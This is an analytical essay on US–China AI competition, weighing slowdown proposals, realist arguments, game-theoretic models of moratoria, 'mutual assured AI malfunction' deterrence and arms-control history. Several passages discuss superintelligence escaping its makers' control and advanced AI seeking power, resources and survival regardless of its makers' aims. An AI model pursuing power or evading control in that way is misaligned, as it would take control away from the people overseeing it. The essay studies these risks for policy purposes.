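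Geoffrey Douglas, in The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), objects that the plan makes the United States hold back "before it can know that China will do the same". He is right about the slowdown among democracies, which would require nothing of Beijing. The possible loss is limited, but only if Washington can measure its lead and return to full speed if the lead becomes too small, and only if the chip controls hold. Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Bessent later publicly complained that the Commerce Department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company through which Chinese firms have obtained access to Nvidia's chips.

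Bauschard, who agrees that America can't simply stop, accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI may escape its makers' control when he writes about safety, but treating it as an obedient weapon when he writes about China. The accusation is only partly fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei first says that Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI, and only then that they could dominate democracies militarily if they avoided those risks. Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks is harder to defend, because elsewhere in the essay he reports dangerous incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

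### What the American officials rejected

The officials who replied in September mostly did not address a slowdown limited by the American lead. Trump told CBS News that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, which is also Amodei's condition for slowing down. Trump also said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", as quoted in TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. If the danger is imaginary, slowing down has no benefit, so Trump does not need to argue that rivals would exploit it.

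Johnson relied on this objection when he rejected a moratorium, telling CNN that "China will overlap us". In the same interview he said of the companies calling for a slowdown, "If they want to slow that down, that's fine." But if every leading American company slowed down voluntarily, China would gain as much as from a law with the same effect. Johnson could answer that companies can speed up again overnight, while Congress might take months to repeal a moratorium. That argument is about flexibility and allows a slowdown that companies can reverse.

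Bessent attacked the legal help that the companies would need to slow down together. Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that Bessent told a House committee the companies wanted to slow down together in return for "a waiver on liability". These look like different requests. A waiver for conversations would most naturally protect the companies from antitrust law, which makes it risky for competitors to agree to hold back. A liability waiver would stop them from having to pay when their products do harm, and Bessent has a good case that they should pay.

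His earlier remarks bear more directly on exploitation. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that in June he named China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI. But *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May he had said Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because of the American lead. On that view, the lead is leverage that Washington would be foolish to give up before negotiations start, but the view also implies that some agreement with China is worth having.

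### When a limit is conditional

Supporters of joint restraint reply that a conditional limit differs from unilateral restraint because each state slows down only while the other does. Either may resume if the other cheats, so neither has promised to fall behind.

Fewer proposals meet this description than their supporters suggest. Amodei's global agreements do, because he would accept only those that governments can verify or that are narrow enough for a breach not to be catastrophic. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) aims for reciprocal restraint, but it asks the two governments only to explore pacing and binds neither. In their July letter, AI company employees ask for the means to slow down but propose no limit. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions about scientific agreement and public support but none about rivals'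 conduct, so a government that adopted its prohibition alone would be restraining itself whatever its rivals did.

Other proposals, including Amodei's slowdown among democracies, openly call for restraint that China would not have to match. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate on its own and probably stay ahead. *America First* raises the same possibility, pointing out that America needs China's cooperation only if China could otherwise overtake it. This argument answers the exploitation objection directly by denying that China would gain much, but it would fail worse than the other answers if the estimates of America's lead were wrong.

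A conditional limit protects a state only if the state can respond in time. Let d be the months it takes to discover cheating, r the months it takes to get back to full speed, and g the months of progress that the cheat gains in each month. The state stays ahead if

g(d + r) < lead

If a state pauses with an eight-month lead and needs four months to discover that a rival is cheating and two more to restart, a rival working at normal speed gains six months and is still two months behind. But if the rival has automated its research and makes three months of progress each month, it gains eighteen months and is ten months ahead by the time the state restarts. The state must also be willing to act on what it discovers, which could mean abandoning a popular treaty on ambiguous evidence.

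The risk of exploitation also depends on what the agreement covers. A government that secretly broke a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI might gain little general capability, while one that broke a limit on AI improving itself could gain a great deal quickly. Amodei lists both as agreements governments might seek, but the realist objection is much stronger against the limit on self-improvement.

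## The case that the danger is shared

The exploitation objection assumes that a state gains by cheating. A government that secretly built superintelligence and then lost control of it would gain nothing, and its own citizens would suffer along with everyone else. Several scholars have argued for restraint on this basis. Their argument relies only on governments' self-interest, so a realist cannot dismiss it as an appeal to goodwill.

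### Survival as a reason to stop

Realists assume that states want above all to survive. If so, states have reason to fear a disaster that would kill everyone, because it would also end every state. The political scientist Nathan Sears concluded in 2023 that a threat to humankind is "by logical extension, an existential threat to national survival". He thought states' failure to remove such threats exposed an inconsistency in realism.

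Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Sears's observation but show why a realist state might build superintelligence anyway. In their example, the United States will soon be able to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. The United States considers a decisive Chinese advantage as bad as a loss of control, so it takes the smaller risk and builds.

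By the same reasoning, an equally selfish American government should stop if the numbers are different. If its engineers put the chance of losing control at 30 percent, the government does better by holding back, even without an agreement. It also does better by holding back if they keep their estimate at 10 percent but a treaty cuts the chance of China building superintelligence from 20 percent to 5 percent.

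A government that thought extinction worse than defeat would stop sooner. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the first atomic test destroying the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman do not rely on his ranking, because in the realist model they use, a state treats both extinction and defeat as the worst case. But extinction is permanent, while a conquered nation can regain its independence, as Poland did in 1918. If a government considered extinction three times as bad as subjection to a China that kept control of its AI, a 10 percent risk of extinction would outweigh a 20 percent risk of subjection.

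### What the case for racing assumes

Katzke and Futerman grant two premises of people who want to race and argue that they make racing dangerous. One is that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the case for racing also assumes that such AI can be built soon and that a rival is racing or is likely to.

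Katzke and Futerman argue that the advantage would be decisive only if AI capabilities jumped very quickly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since otherwise a nuclear-armed loser could threaten to retaliate.

If China expected to lose its nuclear deterrent, it would have a reason to attack the American project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or with missiles aimed at data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but its construction sites, energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but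 then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety work. Better protection against spies would not remove the danger, because China would have more reason to attack if it could no longer steal American models.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the United States could lose the race, that the race could start a war, and that humans could lose control of AI. But they doubt that China or the United States would deliberately attack the other's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over "ostensibly harmless activity" in data centres. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly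 and rapidly improving itself. They note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

They also describe how a race could lead to war without anyone planning to attack an AI programme. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Intelligence officers cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength and expect to win. A race would also add to tension over Taiwan, which supplies a large share of the world's advanced chips. These dangers are more plausible than a planned strike because they do not require either government to believe in superintelligence.

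Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the racers' premises, if true, make it more likely. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers. The rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave engineers little time to find out whether methods that controlled weaker systems still worked.

Supporters of racing can reply that faster progress gives safety researchers better systems to study and use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may help, but point out that if racing doubled the pace, researchers would have half as long with each generation of AI before a stronger one replaced it. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer that cannot stop without falling behind.

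Rendall and colleagues note that some arguments for expecting loss of control resemble realism. Power, resources and survival help with almost any goal, so an advanced AI might seek them whatever its makers wanted, much as realists expect states to do. If one state gained a decisive advantage, it could replace anarchy with a hierarchy that it led. If its AI then escaped control, the AI might lead the hierarchy instead. The resemblance doesn't show that AI systems will seek power, but a realist who assumes the worst about other governments' intentions needs a reason to trust an AI more.

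The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe would remain even if engineers solved the control problem. Whoever had a decisive weapon against other states could also use it against their own country, which would make a coup much easier. Racing would increase this danger because the work would have to be quick and secret, with little public oversight. They conclude that an American victory over China could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

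This should worry American citizens, but it is a weaker argument from state interest, because a state can survive as a dictatorship and the officials who decide whether to race may expect to hold the new power themselves. China's leaders have no liberal democracy to lose, but they might still hold back for fear that the people running the project would overthrow them. An American president could have the same fear.

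These arguments all concern a race for AI that would give its owner a decisive advantage. A government that wants AI for economic growth or better drones can reject the idea of decisive advantage and still compete hard. Katzke and Futerman allow for this by distinguishing a race to superintelligence from the more common American policy of staying ahead of China in technology generally. Their argument against Aschenbrenner therefore does not apply to much of the existing competition.

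### Safety work alone and with China

Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. They write that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules, or disarm it and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

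Their best criticism is that Aschenbrenner assumes Washington would treat safety as important once it was ahead. They observe that the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. His defenders could answer that he wrote before Trump's return to office, and that a later government might care more. But the United States would then be racing without knowing whether the government in office when it needed to slow down would care about safety.

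Rendall and colleagues want the United States to make AI safer, both alone and with China, and to avoid provoking a race. In their view, China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence but might start if it thought the United States was. Joint research would make it more likely that whichever country first deployed superintelligence knew how to control it. They suggest starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

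The United States could also do safety research alone and give away the results. No state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think this kind of work might succeed where limits on development fail, partly because better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

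This proposal largely avoids the exploitation objection, because a country that publishes safety research does not have to slow down. But the comparison with nuclear locks is imperfect, because better control makes an AI system more useful to its owner's army, while a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. American officials would probably be more willing to share methods for detecting a dangerous system than methods for making one obey, but engineers may find it hard to separate the two.

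### Two models of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a selfish state would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. It has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. Another, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the paper on the triple risk, so the agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than if separate groups had written them.

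In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. If a state that races reaches superintelligence first, there is a 15 percent chance, based on surveys of AI researchers, of a catastrophe that ruins both countries. There is no such risk if a state that pauses gets there first. A state's best choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how bad a catastrophe would be and how uncertain the technology is.

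The main result is that both states will pause for selfish reasons if a catastrophe is bad enough compared with the benefits of winning. If they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, both race. In between, sometimes each state will pause only if it trusts the other to pause. Sometimes the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Realists warn about this last outcome, and here the leader pauses out of self-interest, without any appeal to humanity.

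The result is less favourable to a ban than the paper's title suggests. In its formulas, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first, though it is less likely to win against a rival that races. Pausing therefore reduces the danger even when the rival races, because the careful state may still win. If pausing meant stopping completely, the racing state would finish alone and the 15 percent risk would remain. The state that stopped would give up its chance of winning without becoming any safer. If its rival were certain to race, racing would then be the better choice in this model, however terrible the catastrophe.

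The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion about self-interest in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can keep adjusting how fast they develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The model assumes that those lost profits are the firms' only reason to avoid a disaster.

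Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, a race that never slows is unstable, because the leader gains by slowing at least briefly, even if its rival keeps racing. At moderate risk, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. In one example, a leader whose rival never slows earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races and 0.3396 if it first lets the rival catch up, so it races for a gain of about 1.5 percent.

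Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But a lead in their model only brings higher profits. It never lets one firm conquer the other, which is what realists fear most. The firms also know exactly how far safety has advanced, whereas governments would have to guess. The model supports the claim that rivals can restrain themselves out of self-interest, but it offers little evidence about rivals who think losing would be fatal.

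### Risk, belief and trust

The argument from survival depends on a substantial risk of losing control. If the United States in Katzke and Futerman's example put this risk at 1 percent, it would build superintelligence even after a treaty had cut the threat from China to 5 percent. The dangers of war and dictatorship would remain, but a government could doubt the danger of war and might not mind dictatorship.

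The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that people once found viruses hard to conceive of too, and that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They are right, but a government that has to weigh this threat against the one from China still needs to estimate how probable it is.

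Leaders also have to believe in the risk. Katzke and Futerman assume well-informed governments, but a leader who believes in the prize but not the danger, as Trump seems to, will race, and will be acting rationally given his beliefs. Someone who dismissed superintelligence would have less reason to race for it or attack a rival's project. Even leaders who believe in the danger may accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warning that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if they found falling behind unacceptable.

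Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, but their evidence is dated. It consists mainly of open letters and polls from 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI that year, the declaration 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that November, and the safety institutes several countries then founded. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Most of the evidence also comes from the United States and its allies, but a stable moratorium would require China's leaders to fear a catastrophe too.

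Even if both governments believed in the danger, they would still need a reason to trust each other. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state does best to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. They argue that inspections would not have to be perfect, because joint restraint is so much better than a joint race that each side could accept some doubt. They add that if both governments were rational, and each knew that the other was, neither would expect the other to cheat.

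The point about inspections is reasonable, though how much doubt a state can tolerate depends on what would happen to it if it alone held back. The point about rationality is weaker, because a rational government that thought it could control superintelligence would still have a reason to cheat. Each government would therefore have to know how the other judged the danger, and realists doubt that it could. Katzke and Futerman also suggest that fear of war might be enough to enforce an agreement, but that fear would not deter much if Rendall and colleagues are right that a nuclear power would hesitate to attack another's data centres.

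Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit they are unsure whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will, which is the case that worries realists most. But they argue that no state has that certainty and that a state's conduct affects what its rival does, so a government that races because it expects a race may help start one.

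## Realists who accept the danger

### Realists and the bomb

Realists had argued over a danger to everyone once before, after the invention of the hydrogen bomb, without agreeing on an answer. John Herz, who named the security dilemma in 1950, wrote in 1957 that nuclear weapons had undermined the territorial state. People had accepted the state's authority because its borders and armies formed a hard shell that an enemy had to break to reach them, but bombers and missiles could pass over it. Herz thought a state that could no longer protect its people had lost its main reason for existing.

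In *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959), Herz proposed that the two blocs first attempt a holding operation, avoiding moves that could start a war. During that time, people might learn to treat the survival of mankind as an interest of their own nation. He called this second stage universalism and defended it as self-interest, since no nation could make itself safe alone any longer. In 1968 he withdrew part of his forecast because nationalism and the territorial state had lasted better than he expected. Rens van Munster and Casper Sylvest, in *Nuclear Realism* (2016), group Herz with Bertrand Russell, Günther Anders and Lewis Mumford, who all thought it was unrealistic to carry on with ordinary power politics.

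Hans Morgenthau took longer to change his mind. In the 1950s he defended the American decision to build the hydrogen bomb and was tempted by the idea of limited nuclear war, as Grieve-Carlson (2007) recounts in *Who's Afraid of Atomic Bombs?*, a review of Campbell Craig's *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003). He gave up the idea by reasoning from realism's own premises. A state that puts its survival first will escalate when it is losing a limited war, so the war will not stay limited. By the early 1960s he was attacking Henry Kissinger and the strategist Herman Kahn for believing that anyone could win a nuclear war. In 1966 he called the nation-state obsolete because it could no longer protect its citizens' lives. He thought nuclear weapons required a political authority above the nation-state, but he was not optimistic that anyone would create one.

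Kenneth Waltz agreed that only such an authority could abolish war and that it was unlikely to appear, but he did not think peace between nuclear powers required it. He reasoned that neither side will attack if each knows the other can retaliate with devastating force after a first strike. When Waltz wrote in 1981 that "more may be better", he meant more nuclear-armed countries, and he thought each needed only enough weapons to be sure that some would survive an attack. Grieve-Carlson overstates this position when he writes that Waltz's reasoning led him to call for an arms race.

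Craig replies that governments may lose control of their arsenals or respond irrationally, and that deterrence cannot succeed forever. If deterrence had even a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 63 percent. Craig thinks fear of such a failure might eventually persuade people to accept a world state, though he sees only a "glimmer" of one.

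Waltz's solution is hard to apply to AI. A missile stays in its silo until somebody launches it, and fear of retaliation can restrain a government from doing so. The same fear would not restrain an AI system that had escaped its makers. To deter a government from losing control of AI, a rival would have to threaten it while its engineers were still building the system.

### Deterrence by sabotage

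*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a threat of this kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang had declared in an advertisement less than two months earlier that America must win the AI war.

Katzke and Futerman argued that China would have a reason to attack an American superintelligence project that threatened its nuclear deterrent. The chance that the Americans would lose control gives it another. Chinese leaders don't need to decide which outcome is likelier, because they have a reason to wreck the project either way. American leaders have the same reason to wreck a Chinese project. If both governments understand this, neither should start a project that the other would destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction",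 or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

For the threat to work, each government must be able to tell when the other has gone too far. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name an "intelligence recursion" as a useful red line, which they define as "fully autonomous AI research and development". A government would have to discover that a rival's AI systems were designing their own successors with almost no human researchers involved. Hendrycks and Khoja think spies could find this out, since security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax".

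Each government must also be able to disrupt something the project needs. Data centres are good targets because they cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to put underground easily. The supply chains for advanced chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying, then moves to secret sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt the training of a model. The next steps are open cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and then missile strikes on data centres. They want governments to tell each other what these steps are and to build data centres away from cities.

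They accept the first claim of the shared-risk framing, that losing control of superintelligence would harm everyone, and use it to explain why even an ally might want to stop an American project. But they reject a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want some of the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think governments will observe a limit only if somebody can enforce it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments would have little reason to accept inspections until deterrence gave them one, so they see MAIM as a possible route to a treaty.

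Supporters of a moratorium have also proposed using force. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international halt whose signatories would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He wanted a group of states to enforce a common rule, while under MAIM each rival judges for itself when it is threatened. Both proposals assume that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds a system smarter than people.

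### Whether the threat would work

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation that advises the US government, doubt that sabotage would deter a determined state. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they object that a state that halted its programme would suffer "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja). Such a state might as well continue and risk the attack.

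A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let holding back be worth 0 and let W be the value of winning. Let q be the chance that a rival stops the project, and S the harm that the rival's attack does beyond ending it. Racing is then worth

(1 − q)W − qS

If S is zero, racing is worthwhile unless the rival is certain to succeed. If W is 100 and the rival has an 80 percent chance of success, racing is worth 20 − 0.8S, so the threat deters only if S is above 25. The RAND objection amounts to setting S close to zero. That is too low for the proposal as its defenders describe it, because a government that gave up only fully autonomous research could keep its other AI work, while one that was attacked might lose its data centres as well.

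A rival could raise S by threatening something worse than sabotage, but the threat might be hard to believe. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that in 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Because of that threat, Chinese leaders considering whether to cripple an American data centre might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

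Hendrycks and Khoja cite American threats of this kind to argue that red lines can deter without being precise. American generals have only loosely indicated which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But if a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it may also protect data centres and the power plants that supply them, so the example also weakens their claim that China could credibly threaten sabotage.

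Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI clearly or possibly fails each of them. For example, everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and a rival may never find one large enough to justify a war. Secret or dispersed data centres could be hard to find, and an attacked state might not know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics judge a plan for pre-emption by the standards of retaliation. They argue that a state that disables a project before completion does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and that the threat of such an attack can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out.

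This deals with some of the seven conditions, but pre-emption makes others harder to meet. A government that pre-empts has to act on an estimate of what a rival is about to build, rather than retaliate after an attack that everyone has seen. If the leading companies are as close to automating AI research as their employees' July letter suggests, a rival trying to enforce the red line must already decide how much human involvement is enough.

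It might also have little time. David Abecassis, another critic, suggests that an intelligence recursion could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. They add that if he is right, governments could agree on an earlier red line, which would leave more time to act but also forbid more ordinary research.

Under MAIM, protecting an AI project also provokes rivals, as one would expect from Herz's security dilemma. If a company moves its computers into a bunker, a rival can no longer stop the company and may conclude that it is preparing a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise governments not to protect AI projects in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. A government that followed this advice would leave its most valuable industry open to attack, perhaps by criminals as well as by the rival it wanted to reassure.

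Wildeford and Delaney sketch an alternative in which the United States refuses the bargain, protects its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it would keep open the chance of an American victory. They also complain that the original paper does not make clear whether it predicts sabotage or recommends it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, presents MAIM as a forecast of sabotage, and that forecast could come true even if MAIM were bad policy.

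RAND researchers have since looked for ways to keep the peace without threatening sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances between the rivals and greater resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War idea of a force that can ride out an attack. They want the United States to deter conflict over AI by becoming harder to cripple, without interrupting its own progress.

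This approach is more promising if superintelligence would not be decisive. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, Waltz's answer still holds between governments, and no government has to bomb a rival's data centres to remain independent. Even then, a country might not survive an AI system that nobody controlled.

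### Détente between rivals

Kissinger's 1957 book had helped make limited nuclear war a respectable idea, and in the 1970s he negotiated arms control with Moscow. In October 2023, a month before he died, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in *Foreign Affairs*. They urged the United States and China, as the two AI superpowers, to begin talks at once, starting with a private conversation between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They rejected a general halt to AI development as unrealistic, because great powers do not give up a technology they fear a rival will use against them. Their model was détente, in which enemies agree to limit the weapons they both fear while remaining enemies.

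The historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, continued the argument in a Hoover Institution working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). He writes that humanity is in grave danger from "an alien intelligence that did not have to invade Earth, because we created it." He accepts the danger that the shared-risk framing describes, but he bases most of his case for an agreement on what each government fears from the other.

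Ferguson compares 2026 with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Anthropic had just given selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls. China had nothing comparable. Ferguson thinks Chinese leaders could reasonably fear an American cyberattack and might act first by taking control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it Taiwan's chip factories. They might not have to invade, because they could start by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave Washington to decide whether to fight over it.

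He gives the United States selfish reasons to negotiate too. It had used up a large share of some munitions in its war with Iran and still could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz at an acceptable cost. Since 2024 it has also spent more on interest than on defence. He wants Washington and Beijing to use their joint hold on advanced AI to keep models like Mythos from spreading, as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb from the late 1960s. He cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, so the two governments would have to agree quickly.

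Ferguson's case depends on whether a government that is behind will bargain. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic weapons, but thinks China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. China Books Review's *Before parity*, published shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, draws on the same history but expects no credible talks on control until China has comparable AI. Bessent's remark that month that Beijing was interested in guardrails because of the American lead supports Ferguson. But China gives up little by agreeing to talk, while accepting limits could leave it permanently behind.

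The same weakness could also lead China towards war. In Ferguson's account, fear of American AI gives Xi reason both to negotiate and to seize control of the Taiwan Strait, and his choice may depend on whether he trusts an American offer. Ferguson concludes that the United States must restrain itself, but he admits that its leaders show far less sign of restraint than Truman's government did when only the United States had atomic bombs. Détente requires less trust than a common front against AI, but each side must still believe that the other would rather make a deal than try to win.

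### Cooperation from strength

A third group would keep the American lead and use it to obtain limited agreements. China Books Review calls this "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation". Washington would not rush to exploit its lead, but would share little until China's conduct changed. Amodei's plan to widen the lead and use part of it for safety is similar, though he wants a broader slowdown.

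Some of the proposed terms would bind both America and China. Each would promise not to attack the other's civilian infrastructure, and they would work together to keep the most dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals. When a new model went well beyond the state of the art, its owner would give others time to repair their defences. China would have to promise the same restraint in case one of its models overtook America's. This promise makes the offer fairer, but it would not restrict China unless China took the lead, and it would then be hardest to enforce.

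In return for Chinese restraint, Washington could let a few important Chinese firms use Mythos to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's engineers would have to run the tests. A cautious Chinese official would probably object that this would show an American company where China's banks or power grid were weakest. Chinese firms could benefit without accepting the offer, because many use global software that American companies would repair anyway.

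Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wants a similar mixture of competition and talks. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, says he worked hard to keep America ahead and that diplomacy is essential because the competition is so intense. He accepts that an AI system with aims of its own could one day threaten humanity, but does not expect the two countries to stop competing because of it. He begins with narrower risks, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, or military systems starting a conflict by accident.

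Rival governments can cooperate on such risks because neither gains when a third party attacks it or a machine makes a mistake. But the model that helps a terrorist design a weapon may also speed up medical research and economic growth. Sullivan sees this as a major difference from nuclear arms control, where inspectors can distinguish fairly clearly between power stations and bombs. Two governments could agree to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and still disagree about every limit that affected their own models.

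This strategy accepts the first claim of the shared-risk framing and holds that common interests have to be established one risk at a time. It rejects the idea that a common danger is a reason to give up an advantage. But the advantage may make China less cooperative. China Books Review proposes tying deeper engagement to measurable improvements in China's conduct in cyberspace, and expects pressure in Washington for tighter chip controls to delay China's progress. It also warns that the further behind China believes it is, the stronger its incentive for sabotage. If that is right, each success in holding China back would make China less likely to meet the condition for deeper engagement.

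## Have rival powers cooperated against common dangers?

Whether China would accept limits on AI while it is behind depends partly on how rivals usually behave. Political scientists who have studied the past century's many negotiations agree that rivals seldom limit their weapons by treaty. They disagree about why, which matters because governments could remove some of the obstacles but not others.

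### What inspectors see

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms. Arming often leaves two rivals about as strong relative to each other as before, so both would gain by agreeing not to spend the money. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state can show that it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect. With enough access, the rival would notice cheating at once and would not need to rely on trust.

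They argue that the real obstacle is that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns what else it holds and how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to let each side see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it would rather attack or arm than comply. If no level of inspection does both, the states will not reach an agreement, even if both would have kept it.

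Coe and Vaynman put the first requirement into a formula. Leaving out their discount for future payoffs, a state will not cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance, G is what the cheat would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. With invented values of 0.2 for λ, 10 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k, the left side is 2 + 8τ and the right side is 7, so τ must be at least 62.5 percent. If spies and satellites can provide that chance of detection from outside, inspectors are unnecessary. If only inspectors can provide it, and they would also learn how to win a war, the rivals will not reach an agreement.

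The model implies that rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors learned only whether a state was arming. Suppose China could build a decisive weapon quickly and the United States could respond only slowly. With perfect inspection, the United States would notice at once and respond no more slowly than it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. This answers the exploitation objection directly, but it doesn't fit an AI pause perfectly, because a country that had stopped its own work and let its engineers leave might respond more slowly than if it had never signed.

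Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where any spy could see it, but a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Checking air and land forces would have required inspectors, which Britain refused. The Admiralty feared inspectors would discover that stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

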